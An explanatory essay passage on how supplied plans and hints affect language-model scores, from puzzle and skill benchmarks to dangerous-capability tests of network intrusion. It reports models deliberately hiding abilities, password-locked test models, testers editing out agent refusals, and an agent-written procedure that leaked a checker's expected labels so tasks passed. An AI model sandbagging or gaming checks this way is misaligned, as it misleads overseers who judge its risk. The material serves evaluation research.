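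The models had to write out every move. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked the moves in order and counted a solution as a failure if any move was illegal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks when it reasoned first, but almost never succeeded with eight or more.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the method in the prompt as pseudocode (a program in near-English) and told the models they could use it to solve the puzzle. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Finding a solution should take far more computation than following one, so the researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a strategy. On the ceiling view, the models had reached a limit that a better method in the prompt wouldn't raise.

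### What critics found wrong with the puzzles

Running out of room to write their answers, as some critics suspected the models had, doesn't explain why they began to fail at the sizes they did. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model reached its output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested models on this puzzle, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. Shojaee and colleagues did accept that length was a concern for very large puzzles, and removed those with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper.

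Another objection was clearly right but has no bearing on the supplied method, because the researchers never supplied one for the river-crossing puzzle. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the original paper's river-crossing puzzles have no solution, so the models had failed at something impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported the same problem. The original paper's revised version uses only smaller river-crossing puzzles, which do have solutions.

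A more damaging objection is that the models probably already knew the method. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and its solution is all over the internet. If a model has learned the method, putting it in the prompt adds nothing new, so an unchanged score is unsurprising.

Shojaee and colleagues answered by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Red checkers start on the left of a row and blue ones on the right, with one empty space between them, and the two colours have to swap sides. A checker can only move forward, either into the empty space or over a single checker of the other colour. The models already failed with four checkers of each colour, a puzzle that takes 24 moves. Supplying the method again made little difference.

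The pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a search procedure in which the model tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to find the solution. A plan that left only execution would give the pattern of moves. With two checkers of each colour, for example, red moves once, blue twice, red twice, blue twice and red once. Models might fail just as often with such a plan, but the experiment didn't test this.

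Neither puzzle therefore shows what happens when a model receives a complete plan it did not already have. The Tower of Hanoi result is still informative about execution. If the models had already learned the method, they had a correct plan with or without the pseudocode, and they failed in both cases.

The models might have failed because small errors add up. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* gives an example in which a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.99%. An answer of 10,000 tokens would then be entirely correct less than 37% of the time. The comment warns against relying too much on such calculations, because they assume that a model can't notice its limits and adapt. Shojaee and colleagues replied to a related objection by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness from its answers. It then failed at eight disks,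 where it had previously solved 18.2% of the puzzles. But errors could still have accumulated, since the most probable token can also be wrong.

The scores are better evidence. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles, which is a cautious reading of "near-perfect". At the same error rate per move, it would have solved about 66% of the eight-disk puzzles (0.95 raised to the power 255/31). It solved almost none, so it must have made more errors per move in the longer puzzles. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles got hard enough, which may be part of the cause.

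### A task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the puzzle results show failures of execution, which researchers shouldn't mistake for an inability to reason. The models followed the right method for many moves before they went wrong, so they evidently knew the method.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests execution by itself, with no planning or outside knowledge required. The prompt supplies the facts in a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn supplies the plan by naming one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. In one example, the first turn names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The second turn names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total to −39.

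All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But when each turn named one word and the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models soon made mistakes. Qwen3-32B made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them, so the errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

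Larger models lasted longer, although the task gave them no chance to use any extra knowledge. So if a large model outscores a small one with the same plan and facts in the prompt, it may simply make fewer slips.

### How small error rates limit long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length at which this chance falls to some chosen level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

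H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5, so at 99% accuracy per step, H = ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. The table also shows the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight and ten disks.

| Accuracy per step | Length at which success has even odds | Chance of 255 correct moves | Chance of 1,023 correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 77% | 36% |
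| 99.99% | about 6,930 steps | 97% | 90% |

A test of single steps would barely distinguish a model with 99% accuracy from one with 99.9%, though the second can work for ten times as long. The formula also means that a model's score with a supplied plan depends heavily on the length of the task. With the same complete plan, a model that is 99% accurate per step would score 90% on ten-step tasks and 37% on hundred-step tasks. Neither figure is the model's general ceiling, because each depends on the task length the researcher chose.

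The formula's assumptions don't hold for real models. Qwen3-32B's result corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the task went on. They suspected that a model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones.

### How errors lead to more errors

To check this, the researchers edited the history of earlier turns so that either all the previous answers were correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise, one early error would have made every later answer count as wrong.

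When the history contained only correct answers, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, probably because the prompt had become long. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for the very large models.

This likely happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Deleting old turns from the prompt helped, which fits this explanation. Deletion works here because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent that deletes its history may lose something it needs later. Telling models to check their earlier answers didn't solve the problem, partly because they also made mistakes when checking.

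The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower accuracy.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps at once. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues named all the words in a single turn and looked for the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. These are the results for some models that reasoned first:

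| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

By the formula, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per word to do this, and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%. These models came out in 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

A model's score with facts and a plan in the prompt is not a ceiling, because reasoning can improve on it. DeepSeek-V3 had all the facts and the whole plan and failed beyond six words. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3 and trained to reason, could handle more than 100. V3's low score was not due to missing knowledge, but it was a poor guide to what a similar model could do with the same knowledge.

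Adding numbers is also much simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three tests of agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved an agent building on its earlier mistakes. These estimates are subjective, because it is often unclear which step in a realistic task was wrong. Such a task may also have several good plans, so an agent that departs from the supplied one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

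### Expert procedures for real work

*SkillsBench* comes closer to ordinary work. Its tasks include finding flood risks in river data and reading the filings of investment funds, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. On average, its Skills raised the pass rate by about 17 points, cutting the failure rate by about a quarter. All 18 combinations of model and agent software improved, but GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 4.1. A high pass rate without Skills didn't guarantee a large gain, since Gemini 3.5 Flash rose only from 41.1% to 48.2%.

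Li and colleagues did not allow a Skill to contain a task's solution. To enforce this, they required contributors to base each Skill on public material or their own professional experience and to write it independently of the test task. An automated check then rejected any Skill containing the task's filenames, special numbers, exact commands or expected output. A person spent at least half an hour reviewing each submission that passed. Of 400 submitted tasks, 87 passed the whole process.

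In a side experiment, one procedure that escaped this filter showed what the filter prevents. A Claude agent wrote its own instructions for repairing a web page whose contents jumped around as it loaded. The instructions named the faulty components and listed the labels that the checking program would look for. Another Claude agent had always failed with the expert Skill, which gave only general guidance, but it passed every time with these instructions.

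Even with the filter, the average gain is probably higher than it would be on ordinary tasks. The reviewers rejected tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference, so a procedure is likely to help on the tasks that remain. The Skills also had an average quality rating of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for Skills in general circulation. The main comparison had no placebo text of equal length, so some of the gain might come from the additional text itself.

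Some Skills also supply more than a plan. On the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that useful Skills often included a ready-made script, described the exact file format the checking program required, or pointed out a property the program would test. A script does part of the work for the agent, so a pass is weaker evidence that the agent could have carried out the procedure alone.

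### The same procedure in different agent software

An agent's score with a procedure also depends on the software that runs it. This software decides, among other things, how the model learns which Skills are available. Li and colleagues tested three models in two programs each:

| Model | Agent software | Passed without Skills | Passed with Skills | Runs in which the agent used a Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
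| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 74% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored eight points higher with Skills in Gemini CLI than in OpenHands, although its scores without Skills differed by only about two points. This is probably because it often failed to open the Skills in OpenHands. It passed 68.7% of the runs in which it used a Skill and about 34% of the other runs, which is almost exactly its score without Skills. Some of that difference could be because it opened Skills more often on easier tasks.

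Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't fit this explanation. It opened Skills slightly more often in OpenHands than in Claude Code but scored eight points lower in OpenHands, so the software must also affect what happens after the agent reads the procedure. A researcher who tested the model in only one program could easily mistake the program's weaknesses for a limit of the model.

Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only four of the 54 runs on a task, so chance may explain some of these results. But the records also show agents abandoning a simple approach that worked for a heavier one that the Skill recommended. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents' skills, defines a skill as including a condition for when to use it. The Skills that did harm often lacked such a condition and described a correct method without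 specifying when a simpler one would be enough.

### Procedures that agents write for themselves

An agent that can both write a good procedure and follow it shouldn't need an expert's. Li and colleagues tested this by having one agent write Skills for each task and giving them to a new agent that hadn't seen the first one's work. Pass rates were lower than with no Skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

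The records suggest several causes for this result besides poor planning by the models. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the new agent neither opened nor mentioned the procedure. In Claude Code, writing the procedure could take effort away from the task. Some procedures were bad, however. One included an instruction to treat a scanned object's measurements as millimetres, and two agents followed it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert Skill included a warning against that assumption.

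*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* put each procedure directly in the prompt, so models couldn't leave it unopened. Models answered 382 workplace tasks in one go, without tools, using either a handcrafted procedure or one written by a model. The model-written version often did better, so the drop in *SkillsBench* doesn't show that models can't write useful procedures. The gains were small, however, averaging 2.8 points even when counting only the better of the two versions for each model.

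When a model revised the handcrafted procedures once, based on earlier failures, scores rose by another 3.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the model being tested. Scores with the original procedures therefore understated what these models could achieve with a written plan. A revision can also make a procedure too narrow. Instructions for handling PDF files that had improved on project managers' tasks lowered scores on data scientists' tasks, and vice versa.

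### When the general principle isn't enough

*EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested supplied procedures on long software projects and found a smaller gain than *SkillsBench* did. A model condensed the records of 30 earlier projects into 20 reusable procedures. An agent using GPT-5.5 then built four new systems, with and without these procedures, and hidden tests checked the results. The old and new projects raised similar engineering problems but shared no business rules or code, so the agent couldn't copy a solution.

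With the procedures, the share of hidden tests passed rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. Results for individual projects ranged from a gain of 14.8 points to a loss of 1.5. The overall gain could be partly chance, because each condition had only 12 runs and procedures made from records with 70% of the text removed scored slightly higher, at 52.6%. Average coding time improved much more, falling from 189 minutes to 84.

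The agent had a fixed plan for the project in every condition, including the one without procedures, so the 4.6 points are what reusable procedures added to an existing plan. Almost half of the hidden tests still failed when the agent had both. One of those tests sends a booking system 64 identical requests at once and checks that it creates only one booking. Even if a procedure includes a step for guarding against repeated requests, the agent still has to write code that does so when they arrive together.

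### Separating planning from execution

A researcher who supplies a plan usually also has the model's score without it. The two results together can suggest where the difficulty lies, provided that the plan is correct, complete and suited to the task:

| Without the plan | With the plan | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The model can carry out this plan, but it may be unable to devise one |
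| Fails | Fails | The model misreads the plan or makes mistakes in carrying it out, and it may also be bad at planning |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model can find a method for this task and carry it out |
| Succeeds | Fails | The plan got in the way, perhaps by replacing a better method |

In the second row, the model failed with a good plan, so a better plan of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. This is the strongest form of evidence for the ceiling view, but it is weaker when the plan leaves out the hard part, as the pseudocode for Checker Jumping did. The cause of the failure may also be easy to fix. An agent that never opened the plan needs different software, and a model that loses track of a running total may only need time to reason.

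Testing single steps can show whether a model fails because it can't follow the method or because its mistakes accumulate. In the Tower of Hanoi, a researcher could show a model the method and a position from the middle of a solution, then ask only for the next move. If the model often gets this wrong, it probably doesn't understand the method or can't apply it. If it nearly always gets the next move right but fails over a full 255-move solution, the length of the task is the problem. Sinha and colleagues used the same approach when they tested looking up numbers separately from adding them.

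A model's success at carrying out a supplied plan does not show whether it could have made the plan itself. To test planning, the model has to devise the method and a reliable program has to carry it out. An unfamiliar puzzle would be a better test than the Tower of Hanoi, whose well-known solution a model could write down from memory.

On the flood task in *SkillsBench*, agents passed 1.9% of the time without the Skill and 68.5% with it. The Skill named the statistical method that US government hydrologists use to estimate rare floods and gave the commands for applying it. The 68.5% is the relevant score for a water agency that will always supply this procedure, but the 1.9% is probably a better guide to how agents would do on a new kind of analysis that nobody has written a procedure for.

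## Hints in tests for dangerous capabilities

A developer who wants to know whether a model could break into a computer network can't control what help an attacker would give it, whereas a water agency can decide in advance which procedure its agents will get. The attacker may have better instructions, better software or more patience than the testers did, so the developer needs to estimate the most the model could do with realistic help.

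### Why testers want an upper estimate

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can clearly do it. A failure is harder to interpret because the prompt or the tools may have been poor. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, therefore consider it harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The simplest type argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it, and the main evidence is that the model failed in tests.

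Testers usually avoid claiming too much from unaided failures. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. The agents completed only the easiest ones, but the researchers warned that the results "do not upper-bound the risk" from a model, since someone could train it further or build better software around it. OpenAI similarly described o3's and o4-mini's scores on hacking competitions as probable lower bounds.

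A model's unaided score can greatly understate its ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times. Most tests also limit how much computing an agent can use. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising this limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

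Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or training. It has no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers requiring testers to put in more effort than an attacker would, but rejects this as probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is enough.

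Hints partly avoid this problem. Testers can give the model part of the solution and see whether it can do the rest, instead of searching for the best possible prompt. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing models on easier versions of dangerous tasks to estimate the "margin of safety", meaning how far a model is from being able to do the real task. Adding a hint is one way to make a task easier. A model that fails even with a good plan is probably further from succeeding alone than one that succeeds when given the plan.

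### OpenAI's three conditions

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on two simulated networks. One imitated the systems of a small online retailer, and the other was deliberately easier, with only two machines. The model always had standard security tools and access to a first machine. OpenAI ran 30 trials per condition on the retailer's network and 16 on the smaller one. It also tested the older models GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini.

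| Help in the prompt | Attempts allowed per success | Models that solved the retailer's network | Models that solved the smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and login key only | 12 | None | None |
| Rough plan added | 12 | None | None |
| Partial solution code added | 1 | o3, o4-mini | o3, o4-mini, o1, o3-mini |

The conditions are only partly comparable because they were scored differently, as the second column shows. In the first two, OpenAI's main score was the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability q, and attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)¹². A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts would therefore score 46%. If the same model, given code, succeeded on 46% of single attempts, the two scores would match even though the code had made success on each attempt about nine times as likely.

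The mismatch doesn't affect the main finding here, because the models had more chances in the first two conditions and still never succeeded. It would matter for a newer model that sometimes succeeded in all three.

The small number of trials is a bigger limitation. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 trials about 21% of the time, and all 16 about 44% of the time. With 95% confidence, 30 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Ruling out success rates above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 failures in a row.

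An example protocol from METR (2024), a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, covers safety arguments that require 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold. The tester must either repeat all the tasks until the confidence interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as above it. The calculation has to allow for the tester's freedom to stop when the results look good.

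The models also made very different amounts of progress before failing. On the retailer's network, they made little progress without help. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further, because it identified the relevant parts of the network and the rough order to deal with them in. Both then got stuck at a step that they could pass only with the code. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every measured milestone without help and failed only at the end. OpenAI warns that it couldn't measure some of the milestones, so this is a rough guide to progress.

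OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of carrying out such operations autonomously, because neither had succeeded without the code. The failures with the plan make this conclusion more convincing than the unaided failures alone. The plan gave the relevant parts of the network, which an attacker who doesn't know the network couldn't put in a prompt, so the models failed even with information that a very good general prompt would lack. But the plan doesn't replace better tools, more computing or further training, any of which might have gotten a model past the difficult step.

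### When a failure shows inability

A model's failure with generous help is evidence of inability only if the model read the help and tried to use it. The older models didn't always read the supplied code properly. Their failures on the retailer's network show that they were poor at using the code, but not what they could have done if software had presented it more clearly. OpenAI says o3 and o4-mini succeeded partly because they were better at using tools and following instructions.

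Models may also refuse to do the task. In the experiment by Kinniment and colleagues, one agent refused ten times during a simulated phishing test, or in about 6% of its actions. A person then edited the agent's output, replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a statement that the agent would make a plan, and let it continue. The edits never included information about the task, so they didn't give the agent a hint. To deal with refusals, OpenAI also tested versions of o3 and o4-mini that don't refuse harmful requests.

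In guidelines published alongside its protocol, METR proposes a rule for which missing knowledge testers should supply. Testers should fix "spurious" failures, which happen because the model lacks a fact that would help with every task, such as today's date or how its tools work. They should count a failure as real if the model lacks a fact or hint specific to one task. By this rule, supplying a plan for one particular network goes beyond good elicitation and creates a different, easier test. Testers should report its result separately, as OpenAI did.

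METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The rule makes sense for a model acting alone, because nobody will be there to supply the missing fact. But a skilled criminal using a model as an assistant may supply that fact, and the score with the hint is then more relevant.

A failure is hardest to interpret when the model is deliberately hiding what it can do. Clymer and colleagues suggest having people complete the test tasks and then briefly training the model on records of their work. If it still can't do the tasks, inability becomes more plausible, although the training might fail for other reasons, such as using too few examples or demonstrating a method that doesn't suit the model. METR suggests also checking the testers by giving them a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt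 contains a password. If the testers can't bring out an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

### Starting the agent partway through

Testers can also help an agent by doing the first part of a task for it. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) divided long tasks into milestones and started the agent at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones. They multiplied the success rates to estimate how often the agent would complete the whole task. If the agent passes each of k milestones with probability p, the estimate is p^k.

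Testing each milestone of a task separately lets testers estimate very low success rates without thousands of runs. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) describes a task with two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20. The agent completes the whole task once in 400 runs on average, so 100 full runs would most likely contain no success. But 100 attempts at each milestone would produce about five successes per milestone, using roughly the same amount of computation. In a simulation, the milestone-based estimates had 9.5 times less variance than estimates from full runs.

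The same group tested the method on ten tasks involving logic, mathematics and code, most of them with GPT-4o, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024). They compared 100 full runs of each task with 100 attempts at each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the expected order, the method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When they counted every correct final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

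The estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. In one task, the researchers expected the agent to calculate a speed in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. A tester who looks for a particular sequence of steps will miss such solutions, and real tasks usually allow more alternatives than these tasks did. Underestimating a model's ability is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

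A good starting position can also make an estimate too high. On one task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven were poor. When the researchers started the second stage from a well-made human solution, the estimated success rate for the whole task rose to 4.3%, while the true rate was 1%. The human solution was a hint, because the agent's own work would rarely have left it in such a good position.

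*Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In its guided mode, the agent answers a series of smaller questions that lead towards the solution. The answers show which parts of the task the agent can do, but the questions also give it a plan for what to find out next.

### What a record of failures can prove

In tests by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at every milestone of a four-milestone task. The researchers put the chance of completing the task in a single full run below 1 in 2,700. But an attacker wouldn't stop after one run, and Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what a record of only failures can prove about a long series of attempts.

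An agent's chance of finishing a task depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose it has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all four in a row, which has a probability of 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. It would need about 101 million attempts on average, counting each try at a milestone as one. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs an average of 100 attempts per milestone, or 400 in all, and will almost certainly finish if it runs overnight.

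For a task with k milestones and a small chance p of passing each one, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues estimate the chance of finishing within B attempts as roughly B × p^k if every failure erases all progress, and (Bp)^k / k! if no progress is lost. They then reanalysed the Gemini record and found that its forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only for up to ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

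Even these limits depend on two assumptions that the tests can't check. The first is that the agent has no other route to the goal, although Højmark and colleagues found that agents often do. The second is that its chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The second assumption could fail if success at different milestones depends on the same hidden factor. Suppose an agent passes every milestone in the 10% of cases where the software suits it, and fails them all otherwise. If a task has two milestones, separate tests would show a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a limit of 1%, but the agent would complete the whole task 10% of the time.

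### Counting the expert's choices

When an agent couldn't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert help it and measured how much help it needed. At each step, the model proposed several possible actions, and the expert chose one that would make progress, without adding any new actions.

The expert's help can be measured in bits, the unit used earlier for leakage. If the model proposes eight equally likely actions at each step and the expert picks the right one, the expert supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits per step, or 30 bits over ten steps. An agent choosing at random would get all ten right about once in a billion tries (2³⁰).

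A model's proposals aren't equally likely, however, so Phuong and colleagues ranked them by the probability the model gave them. The expert took the first one that would help, and if it was number i on the list, the cost was

cost in bits = log₂(i × (i + 1))

The first proposal therefore counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the eighth as about 6.2. The method estimates the agent's chance of succeeding alone by multiplying the values of 1 / (i × (i + 1)) for all the steps.

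The formula counts one bit even when the agent's first proposal is right, which halves the estimated chance of success. An agent whose first proposal is right at all ten steps might succeed alone nearly every time, but the formula gives it a chance of 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰). Adding ten trivial steps at the end, such as printing a short message, would lower the estimate to about one in a million without making the task noticeably harder. Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between these estimates and true success rates, and the estimates were always too low.

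The number of bits also depends on the expert, since another expert might recognise a promising action further up the list or miss it altogether. Developers can still use the number to compare how much help two models need on the same task with the same expert. But *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* argues that no formula could convert it into a reliable probability, because an easy task with many steps can require as many bits as a hard task with few.

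### Accidental help and newer models

If a model fails a task even with help, that can be strong evidence that it lacks the ability, especially if the testers gave it a lot of help. Success with help is weak evidence that the model could act alone, and it becomes weaker as the testers give more help. For example, o3 might never have written the code that OpenAI supplied.

Testers could also give help by mistake. Suppose a setup error gives an agent more access to a simulated network than the testers intended, which is much like starting it at a later milestone. If the agent still fails, its failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded from the intended starting point, so they have to fix the error and rerun the test.

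Even a convincing failure is evidence only about the model that failed, and later models may succeed. On the retailer's network, all three older models failed with the partial code, but o3 and o4-mini succeeded with it. OpenAI predicted that later models would do better on both networks, and had begun building harder tests.

Some developers build in a safety buffer, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes. They set an alert threshold far enough below the dangerous level that a model shouldn't be able to cross the gap before the next round of tests. Hints can help to set that threshold. If a model succeeds only when given a rough plan, it may not be dangerous by itself yet, but its developer has reason to test the next version sooner.
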